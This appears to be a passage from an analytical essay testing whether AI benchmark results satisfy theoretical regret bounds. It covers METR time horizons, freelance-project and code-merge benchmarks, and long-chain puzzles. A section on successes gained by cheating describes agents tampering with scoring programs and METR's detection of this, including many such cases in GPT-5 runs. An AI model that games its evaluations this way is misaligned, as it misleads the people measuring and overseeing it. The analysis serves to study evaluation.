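METR estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

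The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR moved from its first suite of 170 tasks to the one with 228. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had made its curves too shallow, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The first five figures in the table predate that correction.

By then the suite was running out of tasks that the best models failed. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

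A month later, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. A few such failures hardly lower a time horizon, but a regret bound depends on them.

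### The November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, METR published results on an extended suite of tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. It takes these figures from the news site The Information and does not give the success rate behind them, which is presumably METR's usual 50%. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon is more than three times that of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

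METR also added tasks that call for judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models had to design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

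Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, whereas every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It isn't obvious how a design can be above the bar and still not be good enough to use, but METR may have set the bar lower than its own needs.

METR had been expanding this part of its testing for months. In June it saw Mythos 5 choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information in an open-ended research task. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 with a dataset of conceptual arguments and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. Three weeks later, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 with the same dataset and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible under extra restrictions.

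That training contest was the main test behind METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, published on November 9. METR (2026) considers the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based on the model's contest result and information from Anthropic. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development, but is uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version.

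The theorems are hard to apply to judgement tasks because nobody knows the best achievable success rate. METR's researchers design evaluations that METR uses, so the best rate for that task must be above zero. A model that could never design a usable evaluation would have a regret of 1, and no useful bound on regret could cover the task. But a handful of rejected designs doesn't prove that a model could never design a usable one. The goal also depends on what the researchers will find useful, which the agent can't observe directly. Even the extended theorem for partly hidden environments would require the tester to describe the researchers' opinions as part of the environment's state.

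### A 50% horizon is an average over tasks

METR says that an agent with a two-hour horizon falls somewhere between always completing the same half of two-hour tasks and completing each of them half the time. In METR's example, which uses tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

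GPT-5 got the same result in all six runs on about two-thirds of the tasks. If it had had an even chance in every run of every task, that would have happened on only about 3% of them. A regret bound (δ) of 0.5 would also have held, and Theorem 1 can work with that value. With GPT-5's actual results, the bound over these tasks is probably close to 1. Bad luck can't explain six failures in a row on a third of the tasks, though six runs are weak evidence about any single task.

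Other models show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, its runs all passed or all failed 83% of the time. If success depended only on the task's length and chance, this would still have happened about 60% of the time, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. Whether a model can do a particular task therefore depends heavily on something other than the task's length.

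Cotra, who works at METR, gives a similar breakdown for Claude Opus 4.6. Of 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, it completed four reliably, ten some of the time, and five never. On the ten mixed tasks its regret is certainly below 1, which would be enough for the theorem in software where every action has a fixed result. The five tasks it never completed are a problem for applying the theorem, unless nobody could complete them. A count for GPT-6 Astra on the same 19 tasks would be more useful here than its horizon.

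Barry lists success rates for individual public tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 did not always succeed.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research, "which does worse" | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression, level 2 | 0% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning for a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Coding contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
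| Fixing a model's embedding | 50% | 100% |

The average success rate on these six tasks rose from 17% to 78%, so average regret fell from at most 0.83 to at most 0.22. Barry chose the tasks because the older model sometimes failed them, which exaggerates the improvement. Evidently, the next model can always complete a task that the previous one never completed. But worst-case regret stays at 1 as long as the first task is possible and Opus 4.6 never completes it.

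A few tasks can also change the horizon itself. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did so well on the last four in the table. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

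METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of statistical method. METR expects a true 99% horizon to grow in much the same way as the 50% and 80% horizons.

The fitted curve implies a time horizon for every success rate. The values for Claude Opus 4.6, calculated from the horizons given earlier, are as follows.

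| Success rate | Average regret, at most | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 90% | 0.1 | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 0.01 | 19 seconds |

The last rows are not reliable as literal estimates, because the curve fits badly at short task lengths. According to Barry, the curve approaches certain success as tasks get very short, but language models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower. Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

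Barry also cites research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts, so some failures on easy tasks don't show a weakness specific to language models. Such failures weaken a regret bound only slightly unless the model fails the same tasks every time.

Even if METR could measure a 99% horizon, the result would not show whether an agent meets the theorems' assumptions. Like Robot A's success rate, the 99% would be an average, which can be high even if the agent never completes some tasks.

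### The dispute over 80% horizons

Barry fitted the curve in about ten other ways. Some used the same slope for every model, some assumed a small chance of failure on every task, and some made no assumption about the curve's shape. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting for errors in the human times raised Opus 4.6's 80% horizon on the standard curve by about 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Under all these variations, its 80% horizon stays between about one hour and two and a half hours.

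In a February 2026 post cited by Nguyen and Fithian, Jonas Moss claims a much larger error, calling METR's 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off" in the title. Nguyen and Fithian's own models predict results on unseen tasks better than METR's does, including near the 80% level. But for the strongest AI systems, their curves nearly match the simpler one they started from, so their work doesn't suggest a tenfold error for those systems.

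An agent's 80% time horizon can depend heavily on whether success is measured on a typical task or averaged over all tasks of the same length. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on four-fifths of one-hour tasks and never on the rest. Its success rate is 90% on a typical one-hour task but averages 72% over all of them, so its 80% horizon is longer than an hour by the first measure and shorter by the second. METR's curve gives an average. Neither measure shows the agent's worst-case regret, which is 1.

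Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a different objection, using data that OpenAI and Google have published on how often their models succeed at tasks from the companies' own work. Naam derives 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google from these data. Naam's extrapolations from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on the verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

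Naam's multiples are probably too high, because they rest on extrapolations from a general index of AI ability instead of METR's measurements. One extrapolation puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. If the 50% horizon were 40 hours and the curve were as shallow as Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon would be about four hours. Four hours is still about 15 times the figure for OpenAI and 26 times the figure for Google.

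Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, which lower the success rate without adding to regret. Naam also discusses this objection. But METR expects a large gap between its suite and ordinary work. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and it found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A regret bound that held for METR's suite could therefore fail badly on other tasks.

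### Hours of human work and goal depth

A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily mean a larger n. METR usually scores the final result of a task, such as whether a program passes its tests. In the goal language of Richens and colleagues, "eventually reach a state in which the tests pass" is a single sub-goal, so its depth is 1 whether the task takes a person ten minutes or a week. Pushing the sticking door fifty times and counting the openings has a depth of 101, though it might take a person a quarter of an hour.

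METR also deliberately leaves out goals of that second type. It wants tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and it would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same logic, pushing a door fifty times is a task of a few seconds done fifty times. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. This requires an agent to keep track of what it has tried, but it doesn't require the agent to compare probabilities, which is how the theorem's test goals reveal a world model.

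Nguyen and Fithian find that, over METR's whole suite, the time a task takes humans predicts quite well how hard it is for AI. But between two and 30 minutes the difficulty hardly changes, so going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If human time were a rough guide to the number of steps, and each step carried its own risk of failure, difficulty should keep rising throughout.

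Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons support the same conclusion. If the risk of failure were the same for every hour of human work a task requires, a 50% horizon of 12 hours would imply an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that.

Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies outside software in which the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly, including METR's own study of video understanding and a study by Mertens and colleagues of a broad range of tasks from the labour market.

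Cotra suggests that very long tasks are easier to break up. A person debugging one failing test has to keep everything in mind, whereas different people can build the parts of a month-long project. In Cotra's view, most projects of many months might be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. Such projects would look more like the theorem's goals, with separate parts to finish in a suitable order. Cotra says that if this were fully true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks it probably isn't fully true, because dividing up a project well takes an understanding of the whole.

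That argument depends on the word "consistently". An agent that completes each part half the time finishes a ten-part project about once in a thousand attempts, unless it can notice a failed part and redo it.

### When people fail the tasks

Human testers don't always succeed either. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR typically collected about four human attempts per task, but it had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded. For those tasks, it used an expert's estimate. Barry finds that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could easily take three. The longest listed times are probably too high on average, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

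Leaving out failed human attempts creates an error in the other direction. If half the people who try a task give up, the average time of those who finish makes the task look easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026) included the failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth in horizons is much better established than any single horizon.

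Regret doesn't depend on how long a task is, but human failures matter because they leave open whether anyone can do the task at all. When several people have completed a task under the same conditions as the agent, the best achievable success rate is clearly above zero, and probably high. When nobody has, the agent might be failing because the task is flawed. When METR revised its original 170 tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or an agent could easily cheat.

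Opus 4.6's five failures on long tasks are hard to interpret because METR timed people on so few tasks of that length that some of the five may never have been completed by a human. A later model can settle whether a task is possible only by completing it. Mythos 5 completed tasks that no earlier public model had managed, which proves that those tasks are possible and that the older models' regret on them was real.

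### Successes gained by cheating

An agent can pass a task without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs. Several people then review the suspicious ones and decide whether to change the score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

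Cheating affects worst-case regret much more than it affects a time horizon. Suppose an agent passes 90 out of 100 tasks in every run, but passes three of them only by tampering with the scorer. Correcting the scores lowers the average from 90% to 87%, which barely changes the fitted curve. It also adds three tasks to those the agent has never completed, each with a regret of 1 if an honest solution exists. If a benchmark doesn't check for cheating, an agent could in principle pass every task without satisfying any useful regret bound.

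The theorem defines a goal as a set of acceptable states or actions, so whether tampering with the scorer counts as success depends on how the tester writes the goal. A run that tampers successfully has a regret of 0 if the goal is "the scorer reports a pass", but fails if the goal is "the program works and the scorer is unchanged". The agent in such a run may know its surroundings very well, because it has to find the scorer and predict what an edit will do. METR's corrections therefore bring the scores closer to the goals that people care about, but changing a pass to a failure for tampering is no evidence that the agent lacks a world model.

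## Freelance projects, office work and mergeable code

METR's tasks have clear criteria and are mostly scored automatically, but people usually judge professional work by whether a client, an employer or a colleague would accept it. Three recent tests judge agents this way. The best agent completes about two-fifths of a set of freelance projects and scores just under half on a set of code changes. No model has yet met the standard the research organisation Epoch AI sets for its own staff.

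### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 240 projects that professionals had finished, mostly for paying clients. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including video, architecture, product design and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, input files and the professional's result. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

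An agent receives the brief and the files and submits its own result. Three people compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. If the professional's version has minor flaws, they forgive similar flaws in the agent's.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (about six), and GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* listed scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

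The evaluators in the 2025 study agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the results would also have agreed about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence that the evaluations were reliable. They reviewed every success and found no wrongly rejected result in a sample of 50. They expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work, so the newer scores may depend more on close judgments.

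Mazeika and colleagues describe which kinds of work succeeded but give no success rates by category. The successes in 2025 were mostly sound editing, images for advertisements and logos, written reports, and code for interactive charts. Agents often failed at architecture, games and websites, where they had trouble checking their results by looking at them or trying them out.

In the same month, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and found that the best models' work was approaching the quality of experienced professionals' work. GDPval leans towards writing, research and administration, while the Remote Labor Index left out most writing jobs, partly because AI could already do many of them. Neither score measures how well agents would do office work in general.

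### What a rejected project means for regret

A tie with the professional counts as a success, so an agent that produced the same files as the professional would pass. If the agent's tools and time limit allow it to make such files, the best achievable success probability is close to 1 on each project, and average regret is about 0.59 for Fable 5.2 and 0.79 for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

The regret on any one project is much harder to establish, because a single rejection is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success probability as high as 95%. If Fable 5.2 had a 41% chance of success on every project, it would satisfy a regret bound of 0.59. If that bound also held for the test goals in Theorem 1, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most 0.1 at depths of 123 or more.

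An even 41% success rate across projects is unlikely, though, because in 2025 the successes clustered in a few kinds of work. If Fable 5.2's successes cluster too, it probably fails some projects every time, with a regret near 1 on each. Testers could check this by having it attempt each of its roughly 141 rejected projects another 20 times. If it failed a project all 20 times, that would put its chance of success on that project below about 14%. With three evaluators per result, at the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes each, the judging alone would take about 1,600 hours.

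### One agent, many kinds of work

Anthropic's comparison also includes other kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Controlling simulated robots (RoboDojo Sim) | 64.9% | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
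| Mergeable code (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |

The rows differ in difficulty and scoring, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean that an agent knows less about that kind of work. Comparing two agents on the same row is more informative. GPT-6 Astra beats Opus 5.5 by nine points at scientific research but trails it by ten at controlling robots, so neither agent is more competent at every kind of work.

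Other comparisons show similar reversals. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's combined index for mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on the one for software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering, and that weakness would limit any regret bound covering all 11 fields.

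### Epoch AI's own work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an October round of testing, six earlier models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It made one attempt at each task, without human help.

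Epoch AI graded the results against the requirements it would apply to a person's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

The 65% is a share of requirements met, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give regret. If the goal is "produce something Epoch AI would use as it stands", the leaders failed all 11 tasks. An agent with an average success probability above 24% would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 11. Epoch AI's staff do this kind of work regularly, so the best achievable rate is presumably high, and the leaders' average regret was probably above 0.75. With one attempt per task, we can't tell which tasks, if any,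 a model would always fail.

Two of the failures suggest different things about a world model. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a finding about those models' abilities. The agent misjudged the effect of its own action and misread the result. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, put too much information into one chart. It may have predicted exactly what its code would draw and still judged poorly what readers need.

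Epoch AI had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. Fable 5.1's regret on that task was therefore below one half. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but it raises an agent's average regret. It doesn't raise worst-case regret, because the tasks that the agent always fails stay in the test.

### Code that a maintainer would merge

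*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark judges code changes by the standards of open-source maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge into their projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and sorted the grading criteria into two groups. *Blockers* cover faults that would stop a merge, such as a wrong result, a broken feature or edits to unrelated files. The other criteria cover qualities such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all gets a weighted share of the points.

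Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) largely keeps this method but has 43% more blockers and draws on more projects. Its model solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Some new criteria test thoroughness. For example, a request may report a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a related part, and the agent should fix both.

Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, and Fable 5.2 has since reached 49.1%. The differences between models are larger on the stricter version 2.0. Kimi K3 was 10 points behind Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 28 points behind on version 2.0.

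A change that clears every blocker can still lose points for quality, so Fable 5.2 must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If the best possible agent would always clear them, Fable 5.2's average regret on the goal "clear every blocker" is at most 0.51. Cognition's original method runs each task five times at each level of reasoning effort, but the published averages don't show how many tasks a model failed in all five runs.

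A repeated failure can be a matter of coding style. One task in the first version asked for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The program's output was correct, but the code failed a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The model's regret is therefore probably near 1 on "write a change the maintainer would merge", but it could be 0 on "make the program print the right warnings". The failure is not evidence that the model misunderstood how the program behaves.

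Task authors also write a different valid solution and check that it passes, to catch rules that only reflect one person's preference. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from being trained on them, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess whether the blockers are fair. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which reviews the earlier version, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports repeated runs on 100 code changes written by working engineers. The reference solution to every task scores full marks, so the best achievable rate is 1. Seven models attempted each task five times, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit on all five attempts. This does not show that the models always fail those tasks, since a model that succeeds 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of five successes in a row. Pigott also chose the tasks because they were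 difficult for current models.

### Missing tools, missing context and rising scores

These failures may be weak evidence of what agents know about their environments. Scores have risen too fast to treat a failure as a lasting limit of language models. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the success rate on freelance projects rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, so the newer model completed at least 56 projects that the older one failed. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher who tested AI on his own work in early 2026 gave it a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of the year. By October, Epoch AI was dropping one of its test tasks because a model could usually do it.

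An agent may also lack a tool that the professional had. In the 2025 freelance tests, GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7% of projects using a command line and 0.8% using a graphical desktop. The difference, about four projects against two, could be chance, but it illustrates how the set-up might affect success rates. Agents also had instructions not to ask questions, whereas a freelancer can usually ask the client.

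Regret is measured against the best possible agent with the same tools and information. If an agent can't play a sound file, no policy with the same tools can check the mix by ear. If a brief leaves out the client's favourite colour, even a perfect agent has to guess. In both cases the best achievable success rate falls below 100%, so regret is lower than the failure rate.

This defence is stronger for some tests than others. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief contained everything the project required. Cognition deliberately leaves some requirements unstated, but expects a good agent to infer them from the existing code. Such restrictions therefore explain at most some of the failures, and they don't explain why an agent would submit an empty file. Among the freelance results of 2025, 17.6% had corrupted or empty files, 35.7% were incomplete and 45.6% were of poor quality, and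 some had more than one of these problems. An agent might submit a corrupted file because it misjudged what a command would do, or because it never opened the file to check.

### No agreed list of states and actions

Theorem 1 needs a list of states and actions, which even a complete record of an agent's successes and failures on this work would not provide. Without that list, neither n nor P has a definite value. Most people would describe the robot's sticking door as either open or shut, but there is no agreed way to describe a freelance project.

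One brief in the Remote Labor Index asks for a dashboard on world happiness, with a shaded map, values that appear when the user points at a country, and a second chart linked to the map. One tester could treat "the client accepts the dashboard" as the only sub-goal, which gives n = 1, where Theorem 1 provides no bound. Another could count the map, the values, the linked chart and the final package as sub-goals, which gives n = 4. The agent's steps can't determine n, because a goal's depth has to be the same for every agent that pursues it. Pigott found that the median number of steps per run ranged from 33 to 166 depending on the model, with little relation to the score.

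The value of P depends on the description too. Coding benchmarks come closest to what the theorem requires, because every run starts from the same copy of the code. If a tester defined the state as the entire contents of the disk, a one-gigabyte disk would have 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states. An agent would hardly ever be in the same state twice, so nobody could estimate P by counting what happens after repeated visits.

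The tester could instead group the states into "tests pass" and "tests fail". Suppose that half of all bugs are easy and half are hard, and that each attempted repair works with probability 0.9 on an easy bug and 0.1 on a hard one. The first repair then works 50% of the time. If it fails, the bug is probably hard, and the second repair works only 18% of the time. The state ("tests fail") and the action ("attempt a repair") are the same in both cases, but the probability of success has changed. This breaks the theorem's condition that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Adding the bug's difficulty to the state would fix the problem, but testers would have to agree on how to measure it.

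When a client or maintainer judges the result, the state must also include that person's preferences, as it would for METR's judgement tasks. A freelance project normally ends once the client accepts it, so an agent can't return to the same client in the same state of mind and try fifty more times. A tester can avoid most of these choices only by separately certifying a narrow step that recurs in the same form, such as running a build command.

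## Puzzles, games and long chains of steps with known rules

A puzzle, unlike a freelance project, has an agreed list of states and actions, and anyone can write down the result of each action. The best possible player always solves a solvable puzzle, so an agent's failure rate is its regret. Testers can also make many puzzles as long as they like, so puzzles are useful for finding out how reliable an agent must be at each step to satisfy a regret bound over a long goal.

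### How reliable each step has to be

The following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose an agent keeps a fraction q of the best achievable success at each sub-goal, independently of the others. Over a goal with n sub-goals it keeps

1 − δ = qⁿ.

The error that Theorem 1 guarantees depends on (n − 1)(1 − δ), which is now (n − 1)qⁿ. A deeper goal raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest near

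n = 1 − 1/ln q,

and setting even deeper goals makes the guarantee worse.

| Success kept per sub-goal (q) | Best depth | Regret at that depth | Best guaranteed error at P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.037 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.012 |

The theorem guarantees little about an agent that loses a tenth of the achievable success at each sub-goal (q = 0.9), since an error of 0.40 is only slightly better than the 0.5 from blind guessing. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 requires a q of about 0.993. Calculating directly from the binomial distribution lowers the required q to 0.968, which keeps regret to at most 0.5 at depth 21.

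### Long sums and a long hash

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured per-step reliability on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. It then receives a list of words and must look up each number and add it to a running total. Even small models get the first step right almost every time.

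When models received one word per turn and had to answer without reasoning first, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per step, q, therefore fell during the task instead of staying constant.

Sinha and colleagues found two causes of the decline in accuracy by rewriting the models' earlier answers. With a history of only correct answers, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation itself lowered accuracy. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy dropped further, an effect they call self-conditioning. In larger models, the effect of length was smaller, but self-conditioning was not. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every answer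 in the history was wrong.

If any error fails the whole goal, the effect of length is a more serious problem for a regret bound than self-conditioning, because nothing after the first error can change the result. Self-conditioning matters when an agent can still recover. In the theorem's test goals, for instance, the robot can take a wrong turn on its way back to the door and still get there.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave reasoning models the whole list at once and searched for the longest list that each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results. The final column assumes that each step is one sub-goal and that the model would be equally reliable on the either-or goals in Theorem 1.

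| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step | Guaranteed error at P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 0.017 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% | 0.038 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% | 0.040 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 0.072 |

On simple steps with known rules, the models of 2025 were already reliable enough for a tight guarantee. But the last column depends on a big assumption. A sum is also an easy kind of long task, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

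*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code, or hash, through 64 rounds of arithmetic. Each round needs the result of the one before. The model called a tool for each operation and had to carry four large numbers from call to call through 196 calls, where one wrong digit makes the final hash wrong.

With one hosting provider, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of these (62%) were correct. Another 71 produced no hash because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers aborted. A success rate of 62% implies an accuracy of 99.8% per call. If all 71 count as failures, the success rate is 20% and the accuracy per call is 99.2%. Under a regret bound, a run that gives no answer is a failure, but it would be unfair to count runs that the researchers aborted. The true success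 rate for this set-up is therefore between 20% and 62%.

These failures weren't independent. Nearly half of the runs without a hash ended within the first 24 calls, and seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, which no successful run did. Pai and Xian also found that success fell sharply when the model couldn't see its own earlier reasoning, even though the model, the prompt and the input were the same. Some hosting providers reject that reasoning when it is sent back, so the same model can have low regret with one provider and high regret with another.

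### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long chains of steps concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

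In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The paper concluded that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities.

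Small random slips would produce much the same pattern. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which implies an accuracy of 99.3% per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, and all 25 attempts at that size could easily fail. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested models on the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly relabelled to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy fell with the number of moves, following the curve expected if small errors accumulate.

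DeepSeek-R1 fails about four out of five puzzles with eight disks, but that can still be reliable enough by the theorem's standard. If each position on the shortest route counts as a sub-goal, the depth is 255 and the regret is about 0.82. If that bound on regret also held for the theorem's test goals, it would guarantee an error of at most 0.10.

Slips explain the results on River Crossing much less well. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat without anyone being left with someone else's partner. The version with three pairs takes 11 moves. A model with 99.3% accuracy per move would complete it 93% of the time, but most of the models failed it. A regret bound that covered both puzzles would have to allow for the worse results of the two.

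Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Lawsen wrote largely with Claude Opus, made three objections:

- With six or more pairs and a boat for three, River Crossing has no solution, yet the models received a score of zero for not solving it.
- Models sometimes cut a long answer short on purpose. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
- When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all of the programs were correct. Lawsen ran only a small number of trials.

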